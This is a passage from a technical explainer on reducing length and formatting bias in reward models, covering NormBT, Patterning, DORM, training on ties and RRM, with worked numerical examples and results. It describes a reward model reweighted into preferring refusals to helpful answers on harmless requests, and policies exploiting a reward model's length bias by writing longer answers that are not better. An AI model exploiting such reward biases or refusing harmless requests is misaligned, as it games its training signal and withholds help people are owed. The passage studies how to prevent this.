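| Llama 3.2 3B, Unified-Feedback | 75.2 | 77.0 | 71.7 | 76.9 |
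| Gemma 2B, Skywork | 78.6 | 80.1 | 77.5 | 80.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Skywork | 80.3 | 81.5 | 67.1 | 74.6 |

In a smaller experiment with five random seeds, the average gain was 1.5 points overall and 5.2 points on reasoning, with a margin of 2.1 points on the reasoning gain. The Gemma model trained on Unified-Feedback also chose better responses in best-of-n selection with up to 402 candidates. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the whole Unified-Feedback collection, so it may share some biases with the models it judged.

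It is less clear that NormBT reduces any particular bias. It multiplies every feature gap in a pair by the same number, which keeps the ratio of length to quality within the pair the same but can change how much each pair counts in training. Suppose the internal state contains only length and quality, and two pairs each have a quality gap of 1, but one has a length gap of 2 and the other has no length gap. With all weights at zero, the ordinary loss pushes quality and length equally hard, since the gaps add up to 2 for each. The distances between the two responses' internal states are 2.24 in the first pair and 1 in the second, and dividing each pair's gaps by its distance changes the totals to 1.45 for quality and 0.89 for length.

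NormBT can therefore correct for the size of the length gaps, but not for how often the longer response wins. In the example with gaps of +200 and −50 tokens, if the responses differ only in length, dividing by distance turns the gaps into +1 and −1, and the length weight settles at zero. But if the longer response wins 82 of 100 pairs and all the distances are equal, every pair gets the same weight and the bias remains.

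The RM-Bench results fit this explanation. In one comparison between two models, accuracy fell from 84.6% to 83.8% on Easy, but rose from 59.5% to 60.7% on Normal and from 29.5% to 32.5% on Hard. The gap between Easy and Hard was still 51 points. NormBT seems mainly to help a model learn small distinctions that it would otherwise neglect. That may weaken a style bias indirectly, but a developer who needs to remove a specific bias shouldn't rely on it.

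Large distances can also reflect differences that matter. With the Llama model trained on Skywork, accuracy fell by about a point on safety pairs and two points on chat. Small distances can come from near-duplicates with essentially arbitrary labels, and NormBT amplifies those labels. Xie and colleagues used curated data and removed pairs with identical ratings, and they warn that noisier data may need more care.

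### Patterning: calculate the weights from a benchmark

Patterning, a method from Wang and colleagues, starts from a desired benchmark result and works backwards to a weight for every training pair. The other methods in this section start from a bias feature or a property of the pair. Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench, whose Easy pairs are bias-aligned and Hard pairs are bias-conflicting for length and formatting.

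They first trained an ordinary reward model from Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 Skywork pairs. For each pair, they then estimated how the model's loss on the Easy, Normal and Hard splits would change if the pair had counted slightly more in training. Retraining the model once per pair would take far too much compute, so they used a noisy form of gradient descent to sample weights near the trained ones, with a penalty for moving too far away. At each sampled set of weights, they recorded the losses on the training pairs and on the three splits.

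Suppose one snapshot has a loss of 0.4 on a training pair and 0.9 on Hard, and another has losses of 0.6 and 1.1. The snapshot that fits the pair better also does better on Hard, so giving the pair more weight should lower the Hard loss. Wang and colleagues measure this with the pair's susceptibility:

susceptibility = −Cov(loss on the split, loss on the pair − average training loss)

If the average training loss is the same in both snapshots, the susceptibility in this example is −0.01. A negative value means that giving the pair more weight lowers the loss on the split. The formula relies on a result from statistical physics, which states that the response of an average to a small change in a system equals a covariance in the unchanged system. The method is closely related to influence functions, which estimate how single training examples affect a model.

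Each pair then has three susceptibilities, one per split. Wang and colleagues chose the target (2, −1, −2), which asks for a higher loss on Easy and lower losses on Normal and Hard. If χ is the table of susceptibilities, with three rows and 74,508 columns, the weight of pair j is

weightⱼ = 1 + α × (χ⁺ × target)ⱼ

where χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of χ and α sets the strength. The pseudo-inverse finds the smallest overall change in the weights that would move the three losses in the desired proportions. Pairs whose susceptibilities line up with the target get weights above 1, and pairs that oppose it get weights below 1 or even below zero. Finally, Wang and colleagues trained a new reward model from Gemma 2 9B on the weighted pairs.

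The theory holds only for small changes, but Wang and colleagues used a strength of α = 250. At that strength, the predicted shifts in the losses are about as large as the losses themselves, and 5.3% of the weights are negative. The theory therefore gives only the direction of the change. Wang and colleagues chose its strength and the target by trying several values.

The resulting gain of 14.2 points on Hard and loss of 14.0 on Easy are averages over five seeds, each with a standard error of a little over one point. The gain is comparable to the best reported for SteerRM, which edits a finished model's internal activations. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, fell from 77.4% to 76.0%.

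Wang and colleagues used the same RM-Bench prompts to define the target and measure the result, so the 14.2 points partly show that the method can reach a chosen target. RewardBench 2 is a more independent check, but they also consulted it when choosing the target and strength. They did not train a policy against the new reward model.

The averages also hide large differences between subjects. Chat accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9% on Hard pairs and fell from 90.5% to 65.5% on Easy pairs, while code accuracy hardly changed on either. Style may still affect the chat scores, even though Easy and Hard are now nearly equal. Chat accuracy on Normal pairs, where the styles match, was 74.3%, and all three figures should be about the same if style had no effect. Perhaps the new model rewards the richer style in some pairs and penalises it in others, so the errors balance. Information missing from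 the concise versions could also account for part of the difference.

### Why accuracy collapsed on harmless requests

RM-Bench includes harmless requests that only sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, where the wrong response is a refusal. On these requests, Easy accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2% and Normal accuracy from 92.2% to 75.4%.

Patterning attaches a weight to every training pair, which makes such a failure easier to trace. Wang and colleagues suspected pairs with a long, helpful chosen response and a short refusal as the rejected one. They searched the responses for phrases such as "I cannot help" and compared the average weights:

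| Training pairs | Number | Average weight |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 74,508 | 0.97 |
| Only the chosen response is a refusal | 2,384 | 0.96 |
| Only the rejected response is a refusal | 3,466 | 0.51 |
| Same, with the chosen response more than twice as long | 2,112 | 0.27 |
| Chosen response more than twice as long, rejected response not a refusal | 10,153 | 0.56 |

The 2,112 pairs with a short rejected refusal had very low weights, and 27% of those weights were negative. After the swap, hundreds of these pairs taught the new reward model to prefer a refusal to a helpful answer. Comparing the last row with the others suggests that length explains about 60% of their low average weight and that something specific to refusals explains the rest.

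To test the diagnosis, Wang and colleagues reset the 2,112 weights to 1 and trained again. The drop in Easy accuracy on harmless requests shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the drop in Normal accuracy shrank from 16.8 to 4.5. The overall gain on Hard was 14.6 points, no smaller than before, and the decline on RewardBench 2 did not change. Reweighting these pairs therefore caused most of the collapse and did not measurably reduce bias.

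Other methods that act on length can do the same damage. A helpful answer is longer than a one-line refusal, so these pairs are strongly bias-aligned, and the 1 − σ(bias gap) rule would also give them low weights, although not negative ones. Of the 2,112 pairs, 1,956 came from WildGuard, the safety part of the Skywork collection. A developer can catch such problems before retraining by averaging the weights over each source and over recognisable groups such as refusals, and can set a group's weights back to 1 if they look wrong.

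### A finer target and transfer to other models

Wang and colleagues also replaced the three-part target with a fifteen-part one, which covers Easy, Normal and Hard in each of five categories. Under this target, the Easy loss in each category should rise, the Hard loss should fall by the same amount, and the Normal loss should not change. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

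| RM-Bench category | Easy, 3-part target | Hard, 3-part target | Easy, 15-part target | Hard, 15-part target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | −25.0 | +36.0 | −2.0 | +12.1 |
| Code | +0.2 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +2.1 |
| Mathematics | −11.4 | +13.7 | −17.2 | +22.7 |
| Harmful requests | −6.3 | +2.9 | −0.9 | +0.8 |
| Harmless requests | −44.1 | +14.2 | −1.7 | +9.8 |
| Overall | −14.0 | +14.2 | −5.6 | +10.2 |

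The collapse on harmless requests disappeared, and average accuracy across the whole benchmark rose by 1.7 points. But accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 4.3 points, three times as much as with the simpler target, and 18.1% of the weights were negative. A target with more parts may make the weights fit RM-Bench more closely and other data less well.

The low weights on magpie_ultra support this suspicion. This set contains 22,624 pairs in which an instruction-tuned model wrote the chosen responses and a less capable base model wrote the rejected ones. Most of the labels look correct, and on average the pairs lower RM-Bench losses. But they lower the Easy losses more than the Hard ones, so the finer target reduced their weight.

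For many purposes, the simple target with the 2,112 weights reset seems to be the better choice. Another option, a milder three-part target, raised Hard accuracy by 9.2 points and lowered Easy accuracy by 6.8, with almost no change on RewardBench 2. But Easy accuracy on harmless requests still fell by 24.9 points in the one run for which Wang and colleagues give results by category.

Calculating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 processors, and each new target requires another training run. Reusing the weights spreads the cost. Wang and colleagues trained three other models with the weights from Gemma 2 9B:

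| Model trained with the Gemma 2 9B weights | Hard, 3-part target | Hard, 15-part target |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | +16.0 | +8.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | +13.6 | +6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.8 | +1.9 |

With the simple target, the weights worked about as well on the smaller and larger Gemma models as on the original, but they worked somewhat less well with the finer target. The gains for Llama were less than twice their standard errors. The weights must therefore reflect something about the pairs that different sizes of Gemma have in common, but a developer using another model family would probably have to calculate new weights.

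### Could length alone have produced the same weights?

Of the surface features Wang and colleagues measured, the word-count gap correlated most strongly with the weights for the simple target, at −0.23. Headings and lists correlated only weakly with the weights, and hardly at all among pairs of similar length. The method thus acted on length more than on formatting, even though RM-Bench varies both. A developer might try reweighting by length directly, without computing susceptibilities.

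Wang and colleagues tried this with weights that decreased linearly as the chosen response became longer relative to the rejected one. They used these weights for pairs within one standard deviation of the average length gap and gave all others a weight of 1.

| Single run | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.6 | 70.0 | 42.0 | 74.0 |
| Patterning, 3-part target | 74.0 | 68.7 | 54.3 | 72.5 |
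| Length-only weights | 46.3 | 66.7 | 72.0 | 64.6 |

The length-only weights did far worse. They replaced a bias towards longer, richer responses with a stronger bias against them, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 9.4 points.

We can conclude little from this result about a milder version, however. The length-only weights fell by about 2.5 for each standard deviation of the length gap, so a pair one standard deviation above the average had a weight of about −1.5. Patterning's own weights fell by only about 0.13 per standard deviation on average, roughly a nineteenth as much. Wang and colleagues describe the length-only weights as matched to patterning's scale, but a slope of about 0.56 across all pairs would have given them the same spread as patterning's. They acknowledge that they did not tune the strength and that another value might give a stable trade-off. The experiment rules out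 one very strong length correction, but it does not compare patterning with the 1 − σ(bias gap) rule, which never swaps a label and takes almost no compute.

### DORM: weight data by its usefulness for validation

Developers also reweight preference data to deal with wrong labels, and these methods can work against debiasing. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DORM*, start with the weight

exp(uncertainty − γ × disagreement)

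Uncertainty is the variance of the reward model's predictions across several runs, each with random parts of the network switched off. Disagreement is the distance between the label and the average prediction, divided by the range of the predictions. The positive constant γ controls how strongly disagreement affects an example's weight. With γ = 1 and equal uncertainty, an example with a disagreement of 1 gets less than half the weight of one with a disagreement of 0.2.

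The disagreement term is meant to reduce the influence of mislabelled examples, but a biased reward model also disagrees with many correct labels on bias-conflicting examples. The term would then lower the same weights that the 1 − σ(bias gap) rule raises. The uncertainty term may offset this if the model is unsure about those examples.

In a second stage, Zhang and colleagues adjust the initial weights while the reward model trains on the weighted data. The adjustments aim to lower the model's loss on a small validation set, with a penalty for moving far from the initial values. Average accuracy on RewardBench was 85.3% with ordinary training, 86.4% with the initial weights alone, 89.1% with the second stage alone and 90.2% with both.

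Unlike the pairwise methods, DORM trains its reward model to predict ratings of individual responses instead of using the Bradley-Terry loss, so features that two responses share do not cancel. It also assigns one weight to each data set, not to each pair, to save computation, so its weights can't separate bias-aligned from bias-conflicting examples within a data set.

DORM and patterning weight OffsetBias, a data set built to counter style bias, in opposite directions. DORM lowered its weight from 0.16 to 0.06 during training, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the data set is noisy or less reliable. Wang and colleagues found that OffsetBias pairs tend to raise the loss on Easy and lower it on Hard, and patterning gave them above-average weights. The two results don't contradict each other, because the experiments used different models, losses and mixtures of data. But if style and quality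 go together in a validation set, examples that separate them will look unhelpful when judged by validation loss. Using validation loss to reduce a bias therefore requires a validation set with enough bias-conflicting pairs.

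## Train on ties

Reweighting changes how much each existing pair counts, but every pair still has a winner. A developer can also add ties, which are pairs of equally good responses to the same prompt. If one response is 300 words longer than another but equally good, the reward model should give both the same score, and training on the pair as a tie teaches it to do that.

Three-label NLI data has no equivalent of a tie, because no label indicates that two inputs should get the same output. Even the "neutral" label describes how one hypothesis relates to one premise, and the classifier learns to predict it like any other class.

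### The loss for a tie

Let d be the reward gap between the two responses. A tie has no chosen response, so the developer can subtract either score from the other. The tie loss is the average of two Bradley-Terry losses, one for each possible winner:

loss = −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d)

The loss is lowest at d = 0, where it is 0.69, and it rises equally in both directions, reaching 0.95 at d = 1.5 and d = −1.5. The first half has a slope of −½(1 − σ(d)) and the second a slope of ½σ(d), so the gradient with respect to d is

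σ(d) − ½

Suppose two equally good answers differ only in length, by 300 words, and the reward model adds 0.5 per 100 words. The reward difference d is then 1.5 and the gradient with respect to d is 0.82 − 0.5 = 0.32, so training pushes d towards zero. With a learning rate of 0.1, the length weight falls from 0.5 to about 0.40 (0.5 − 0.1 × 0.32 × 3). The next step is smaller because d is now about 1.2.

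Training on ties does not require new training code. The developer can add each tie twice at half weight, once in each order, or add it once in a random order. Random labels have the right effect on average. In the example, when the longer answer is labeled the winner, the residual is 0.18 and the length weight is pushed up. The opposite order has a residual of 0.82 and pushes the weight down, so the average is a downward push of 0.32.

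A bias-conflicting pair also lowers the length weight, but it keeps lowering it past zero. The table gives the push on the length weight per 100 words of length difference, before multiplying by the learning rate. It assumes that the scores differ only because of length.

| Score advantage of the longer response | Push from a tie | Push from a pair the shorter response won |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | −0.45 | −0.95 |
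| 1.5 | −0.32 | −0.82 |
| 0.5 | −0.12 | −0.62 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| −0.5 | +0.12 | −0.38 |

With too many bias-conflicting pairs, the reward model can learn to penalise length. Ties pull the weight on length back to zero, whether it is positive or negative. They also avoid the overcorrection that a regression on length alone can cause, because the two responses in a tie are equally good, which leaves only the effect of length itself.

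A tie has no effect on the weight of a feature that its two responses share, because the gap in that feature is zero. This protects what the model has learned about quality, but it also means that a tie between two polite answers can't correct a bias about politeness. When several bias features differ, the tie only constrains their total effect. If the longer answer gains 1 point for its length and loses 1 for having fewer lists, d is zero and the tie changes neither weight, although the model has both biases. The training data therefore needs ties whose responses differ in many features and in different combinations.

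### How bias features get their weight

In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) give a theory of why preference training learns bias features and how ties reduce the effect. They analyse DPO with a log-linear policy, in which a response's probability is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of its features. The loss is then a logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features, as it is for a linear reward model.

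They divide features into causal ones, which determine a response's quality, and spurious ones, which are the bias features. They assume that changing only the spurious features does not change annotators' preferences. If so, any reliance by the reward model on spurious features must come from their correlation with causal features in the data.

To solve for the weights, they assume that reward gaps are small and replace σ(z) with the straight line ½ + z/4. The error is below 0.02 for gaps up to 1 and below 0.12 for gaps up to 2. With one quality feature, one length feature and DPO's scale parameter set to 1, the weights settle where

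Q × w(quality) + C × w(length) = 2 × mean quality gap

C × w(quality) + L × w(length) = 2 × mean length gap

Q and L are the mean squared gaps in quality and length, and C is the mean product of the two gaps. Solving for the length weight gives

w(length) = 2 × (Q × mean length gap − C × mean quality gap) / (Q × L − C²)

Length can get a weight in two ways. The first is mean spurious bias, in which chosen responses are longer on average. If C is zero, the weight is 2 × mean length gap / L, as in a model with length as its only feature. The second is leakage, in which length gaps and quality gaps go together, so C is not zero. Leakage can give length a weight even if the mean length gap is zero. In that case, a positive C makes the length weight negative in this two-feature model, so leakage does not always produce a preference for long answers.

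Suppose Q = L = 1, C = 0.5 and the mean quality gap is 0.5. The mean length gap then determines the result:

| Mean length gap | Quality weight | Length weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | −0.67 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.27 |

Moya and colleagues prove that if either channel is present, the spurious weights are "generically" nonzero, meaning they are zero only if the two channels happen to cancel exactly, as in the middle row.

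If annotators follow a Bradley-Terry model based on quality alone, and the reward model's features fully capture that quality, the two channels always cancel. With enough data, logistic regression then finds the correct weights, including zero for length, so clean labels are enough in this case.

Real reward models can't measure quality perfectly. If a model misses some factual errors, and longer answers in its training data tend to have fewer errors, length gives it extra evidence about quality, so using length lowers the loss even if no annotator cared about length. The synthetic data in *Selective Tie Learning* works this way. The labels depend only on a hidden utility. The core (causal) features reveal that utility with some noise, and the spurious features give further evidence about it.

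More data of the same kind doesn't help, because it only makes the model's estimate of this relationship more precise. Moya and colleagues split a model's shortfall in deployment into two parts. One is estimation error, which shrinks as the number of training pairs grows. The other comes from the difference between training and deployment data, and doesn't change with the number of pairs.

That second part does harm only if the relationship changes. The average loss rises by roughly half the length weight times the fall in the mean length gap. With a length weight of 0.27, a fall in the mean gap from 0.35 to −0.35 adds about 0.09 to the loss. If the gap stays at 0.35, relying on length adds nothing to the loss. But a policy trained against the reward model is likely to change the relationship, since it can write answers that are longer without being better.

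### What ties add to the equations

Ties with balanced labels have a mean length gap of zero and a quality gap of zero, so in the two equations they increase L and change nothing else. If a developer adds one tie for every three ordinary pairs, and the ties have a mean squared length gap of 3, L rises by 1. In the last row of the table, the length weight then falls from 0.27 to 0.11 and the quality weight rises from 0.87 to 0.94. The length weight had included part of the effect of quality, and adding ties shifts some of that effect back to the quality weight.

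For a simplified case in which all spurious features vary equally and independently, Moya and colleagues give an upper limit on how much of the spurious weight remains:

αV / (αV + (1 − α)T)

Here α is the share of ordinary pairs, V is the mean squared gap of a spurious feature in those pairs, and T is the same quantity in the ties. If T is five times V, at most 64% of the spurious weight remains with 10% ties, 38% with 25%, and 17% with 50%. Doubling T has the same effect as doubling the ratio of ties to ordinary pairs, which is a reason to use ties with large differences in length.

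The general result assumes that reward gaps are small and that the two responses in each tie match on the causal features. With several spurious features, the proof also needs a stability condition, which excludes sets of ties that strengthen the overall pull towards spurious features. Even when this condition holds, ties that vary only in length can shift weight onto a related feature. If long answers also tend to have lists, the model can replace part of its length weight with a list weight. Similarly, when LMSYS left length out of its leaderboard regression, the weight for lists rose.

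### Experiments with known quality

In linear models with five causal and five spurious features, the reduction matched the formula with T equal to five times V. Moya and colleagues also tested small neural networks, which received a random nonlinear mixture of the features and so had no direct access to the spurious ones. Without ties, accuracy was about 70 percentage points higher on pairs where the spurious features pointed to the better option than on pairs where they pointed to the worse one. This is the same kind of comparison as Easy versus Hard in RM-Bench. When ties made up a quarter of the data, the difference fell to about 45 points.

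With ties added to the training data, accuracy rose from about 25% to 70% on data with the spurious correlation reversed. Adding more ordinary pairs had not improved it. The ties had little visible effect on small data sets, where the networks still made many errors for lack of data.

A test with a language model used generated pairs of hotel descriptions. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better. Features such as building age and lobby size had no effect on quality but correlated with it in the training data. The model was trained with DPO, and its accuracy was measured with the correlation intact, removed and reversed.

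| Training data | Correlation intact | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| Ordinary pairs and ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

The ties had nearly equal utility but large differences in the spurious features. Ties with smaller differences in those features raised accuracy on the reversed data to only 77%, so the gain did not come just from having more examples. It is unclear how many ties the main result needed, because the paper defines its mixing value of 0.3 as the share of ordinary pairs, but the value is probably the share of ties.

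The model still relied on the spurious features to some extent, since its accuracy fell by more than nine points when the correlation was removed. The reversed data was easier, probably because the spurious features then always work against quality by an amount that grows with the quality difference. If their weight is small enough, quality decides every comparison. When the correlation is removed, the spurious features vary at random and can outweigh a small difference in quality. A developer should therefore test with the correlation reversed and with it removed.

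### From DPO to a separate reward model

The theory applies directly to a linear reward model. Moya and colleagues point out that setting DPO's scale to 1 and removing the starting model from the formula gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The two channels, the limits of more data, and the effect of ties are then the same as for DPO.

Ties can do more for a reward model than for DPO. The implicit reward in DPO measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. A tie pushes the gap in implicit reward to zero, which restores the starting model's preference between the two responses, even if that model was already more likely to write the longer one. In a separate reward model, d is the difference between two scores, so a tie also counteracts a preference inherited from pretraining. In the earlier example, no training pair could change the reward model's politeness weight of −1.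 Ties between polite and rude versions of the same answer would move that weight towards zero.

The experiments support training on ties less strongly for reward models than for DPO. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues trained a small neural reward model on ties, but they used synthetic features rather than text. Neither paper trained a policy against a reward model that had learned from ties, so it is untested whether ties would stop a policy from exploiting the remaining bias.

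### Where ties come from

Annotators who can mark two responses as equally good provide ties at no extra cost, and the tied responses can differ in features that the developer never thought to list. Developers often discard these pairs because the Bradley-Terry loss needs a winner. For example, Xie and colleagues removed pairs with identical ratings before training with NormBT.

If the developer knows which feature causes the problem, editing gives more control. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues kept the better hotel's price, distance and rating and replaced its spurious details with those of another hotel. In a second task, they paired a safe response containing emojis with the same response without them. They suggest similar edits for features that a developer only suspects, such as verbosity or formatting, as long as the content stays the same. When the developer doesn't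 suspect a particular feature, responses to other prompts can supply roughly neutral pairs, as in the methods of Liu, Xiong and colleagues and of Srivastava and colleagues.

Editing an answer for length produces a tie only if the two versions are equally good. An answer with 200 words of padding may be worse than the original because it wastes the reader's time. If annotators prefer the short version, the pair belongs in the data as an ordinary preference. Labeling it a tie would teach the reward model to ignore a difference that people care about.

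### Pairs that only look equally good

A more basic objection is that people can only judge whether two responses look equally good, not whether they are, and features such as confident wording affect how good a response looks. If a confident wrong answer and a plain correct one look equally good, a tie between them trains the reward model to give them the same score.

Training on ties can't make a reward model better than the best judgements available, but it can stop the model from relying on a feature more than annotators do. Suppose annotators value 100 extra words as much as 0.2 units of quality. They would call two answers equal if one is 200 words longer and 0.4 units worse. A reward model with a weight of 1 per unit of quality and 0.5 per 100 words gives the longer answer an advantage of 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6. Training on this tie lowers the length weight and slightly raises the quality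 weight until the length weight is 0.2 times the quality weight. The model then keeps the annotators' preference for length without exaggerating it.

Developers could also use careful checking to find ties. An annotator who spends a minute on each answer may be impressed by confident wording, while one who looks up the facts is less likely to be. If two answers are still equal after the slower check but differ in how impressive they look at first, training on them as a tie would lower the weight the reward model gives to first impressions. The developer could use quick judgements for most of the data and slow ones for the ties. This is plausible, but the experiments in both papers do not test it, because their ties come from known or controlled differences in quality.

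### Errors in the labels

Small differences in quality between tied responses do little harm. If one response is slightly better, training on the pair as a tie lowers the model's weight on quality only in proportion to that gap. Moya and colleagues used approximate ties in their neural-network and hotel experiments, and accuracy did not fall on data where the correlation still held.

False ties do more damage when the answers differ greatly in quality. Suppose a correct answer and a wrong one are the same length, and the reward model scores the correct one 2 points higher. If the annotator misses the error and marks them as equal, the gradient is 0.38, and all of it makes the model less sensitive to errors. If the wrong answer is also more polished, the same update increases the weight on polish.

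The order of the responses can also introduce a bias. If a script always stores the original answer as "chosen" and the shortened copy as "rejected", every tie becomes an ordinary pair in which the longer response won. Training on these pairs would then strengthen the length bias that the ties were meant to reduce. Storing each tie in both orders prevents this, and the gap statistics will show if it has already happened.

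A small bias is most likely to decide an annotator's choice when two answers are close in quality. If annotators have to choose between equally good answers and pick the longer one 60% of the time, a reward model trained on their choices learns a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, in favour of the longer one. It is better to let annotators mark a tie than to ask them to look harder for a winner.

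### Choosing ties on a fixed budget

Ties are much more useful for training when the reward model gives the two responses very different scores, because the gradient is larger. A score gap of 0.2 produces a gradient of only 0.05, while a gap of 3 produces one of 0.45. *Selective Tie Learning* uses this difference to choose a small number of ties from a larger pool.

Under the simpler of its two rules, the developer trains a model on the ordinary pairs alone, uses it to score both responses in every candidate tie, and keeps the ties with the largest gaps between the two scores, in either direction. The developer then trains a new model on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties. Moya and colleagues prove that, to a first approximation, no other rule based on the gaps alone does better on average, assuming that the feature gaps in the ties follow a normal distribution with the same shape as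 in the ordinary pairs.

The second rule estimates each tie's influence, meaning how much adding it would reduce the model's reliance on spurious features. The estimate accounts for the direction as well as the strength of the tie's effect on the weights, and for how the ordinary pairs would counteract that effect. A tie can increase the reliance, because training on it also changes the weights of related features. In a linear model, the estimate had the correct sign for 99.8% of ties. But the rule requires the gradient of every tie, an estimate of the curvature of the loss, and a separate set of ties for measuring the reliance.

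The table compares the simpler rule with random selection from the same pool. The first two columns of results give accuracy when the spurious correlations are reversed.

| Task | 500 ties: largest gaps | 500 ties: random | Ties needed to beat 750 random ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 92.1% | 74.6% | 300 |
| Emojis | 68.4% | 59.3% | 500 |

With the small neural reward model, 500 selected ties improved accuracy on reversed data by about 7.5 points over 500 random ties, and also did better than 1,500 random ones. The influence rule performed about as well as the simpler rule on the synthetic data and hotels but worse on emojis, so there is little reason to use it instead.

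Accuracy on reversed data can also rise because a model has learned the opposite bias. To check for this, Moya and colleagues tested the linear model on data in which the spurious features carried no information. Accuracy was 71.0% without ties, 77.1% with 100 random ties and 80.2% with 100 selected ties, so the selected ties did reduce the bias. On data like the training set, accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.2% when the model trained on the whole pool. Some loss is unavoidable there because the spurious features help predict the label.

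These experiments used ties that were equal by construction. With ties from annotators, choosing the largest gaps could select many false ties, because a large gap may reflect a real difference in quality that the annotator missed. If 50 of 1,000 candidates are false ties and the model gives all 50 large gaps, a selection of 100 could be half false ties, compared with 5% of the pool. A developer who uses this rule should have someone recheck the selected ties before training, which is practical when there are only a few hundred.

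## Build counterfactual pairs

In a counterfactual pair, one chosen factor changes and the others stay fixed. Editing an answer to produce a tie is one way to build such a pair. The idea comes from classification, where Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) used it to reduce models' reliance on spurious patterns. They had people make small edits that changed each text's correct label, then added the edited texts to the training data with their new labels.

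The SNLI premise about the woman who talks to two men on a loading dock contradicts "Nobody on the dock is talking". Changing the last word gives "Nobody on the dock is alone", which the premise entails. If a classifier starts with all its weights at zero, it gives each label a probability of one third. The contradiction example then raises the contradiction weight for "nobody" by η × 2/3, and the entailment example lowers it by η × 1/3. The entailment weight changes by the same total, so the word no longer separates these two labels. But both examples lower the neutral weight, so the classifier still learns that "nobody" is evidence against "neutral" until someone adds a neutral version.

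With preference data, the original and the edit can form a single pair. If both responses contain "nobody", the pair leaves that word's weight where it was, even if the weight is already too large. A developer therefore has to decide which gap to open and which to close:

| What changes | Example | Label | Intended feature gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, with style held fixed | Insert a factual error without changing the length | The more accurate version wins | Quality gap positive, length gap zero |
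| Style, with quality held fixed | Reword an answer at greater length | Tie | Quality gap zero, length gap large |
| The prompt, with both responses kept | Put two cooking answers under a history question | Tie | No gap in relevance, length gap as in the original pair |

A quality edit raises the weight on quality and can lower the length weight only indirectly. A model that predicts quality more accurately has smaller residuals on the ordinary pairs, leaving less error for length to explain. Style edits and prompt swaps affect the length weight directly, through the tie loss.

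### RRM: borrow responses from other prompts

RRM, the method of Liu, Xiong and colleagues, needs no editing. It starts from a causal graph of how a preference label arises. The prompt and the two responses determine a contextual signal, which is how much better one response serves the prompt than the other. The responses alone determine an artifact, such as a difference in length or a stock opening like "Sure, here is the response:". The contextual signal affects the label, and the artifact may affect it too.

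Liu and colleagues prove that ordinary preference data can't answer this question when the signal and the artifact are perfectly correlated. Suppose the length gap is always exactly twice the quality gap, and the true preference probability is σ(quality gap), which ignores length. Then σ(½ × length gap), which ignores quality, fits every pair equally well, and so does σ(3 × quality gap − length gap), which penalises length. The proof doesn't cover partial correlation, where some pairs break the pattern and provide evidence about which formula is right.

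To break the correlation, RRM combines each prompt with its own two responses and the chosen and rejected responses from each of two other randomly drawn examples. These six responses make 15 pairs. The original pair keeps its label. In eight pairs, only one response belongs to the prompt, and RRM labels that response the winner even if annotators had rejected it. In the remaining six, neither response belongs to the prompt, and RRM labels the pair a tie.

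This adds 14 new pairs for each of about 700,000 originals, and most of the new pairs are very easy. Liu and colleagues therefore trained an ordinary model first and ran it on a random half of the new pairs. They kept a pair only if the predicted probability was at least 0.2 away from the target, which is 1 for a win and 0.5 for a tie. The final training set had 2.4 million pairs, so they kept roughly a third of the pairs they checked. For ties, this filter resembles the rule of keeping those with the largest score gaps.

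The reward models were pairwise rankers built on Gemma 2 9B. The policies in the table were trained with DPO on responses labelled by each ranker.

| | Ordinary ranker | RRM |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, average | 80.61% | 84.15% |
| RewardBench, chat | 97.77% | 96.51% |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 51.54% | 65.57% |
| RewardBench, safety | 78.54% | 83.90% |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 94.58% | 90.62% |
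| Policy: length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 33.46% | 52.49% |
| Policy: uncorrected win rate | 41.07% | 43.31% |
| Policy: average length in characters | 2,416 | 1,723 |

The length-controlled win rate rose by 19 points but the uncorrected one by 2, so most of the improvement comes from the policy winning about as often with much shorter answers. A policy trained with ODIN, the two-headed model, wrote even shorter answers (1,559 characters) but won less often on both measures.

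RRM also helps scalar reward models. Srivastava and colleagues reran it with the Bradley-Terry loss on another data set, and it raised RewardBench accuracy from 79.14% to 83.46%.

### Do off-topic responses teach more than relevance?

More than half of RRM's new pairs set a relevant response against an irrelevant one. A model can get all of them right by checking whether the response matches the prompt, so it is unclear why these pairs should reduce length bias.

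Suppose the reward model from the tie example, which adds 0.5 per 100 words, is trained on these pairs, and the off-topic response is 300 words longer in half of them and 300 words shorter in the other half. Before the model gives relevance any weight, the average push on the length weight is the same as for a tie, −0.32 per 100 words of difference. Once relevance adds 6 to the score, the residuals are 0.011 and 0.0006, and the average push is about −0.005. These pairs then have about a sixtieth of the effect of a tie, because relevance already explains the label.

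But the experiments suggest that the reward model learned more than relevance from the off-topic pairs. When Liu and colleagues left out the ties, the length-controlled win rate was still 51.73% and the average length was 1,722 characters. The policy had generated all the candidate responses to each prompt, so a preference for relevance would do little to favour shorter ones.

The filter probably explains this. It keeps an off-topic pair only if the ordinary ranker gives the relevant response a probability of 0.8 or less. A ranker biased towards length will give such low probabilities most often when the irrelevant response is longer, so the remaining pairs should be disproportionately bias-conflicting. The length statistics are consistent with this explanation. In the original data, about 60% of chosen responses were longer than the rejected ones, whereas in RRM's training data the chosen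 responses were slightly shorter on average.

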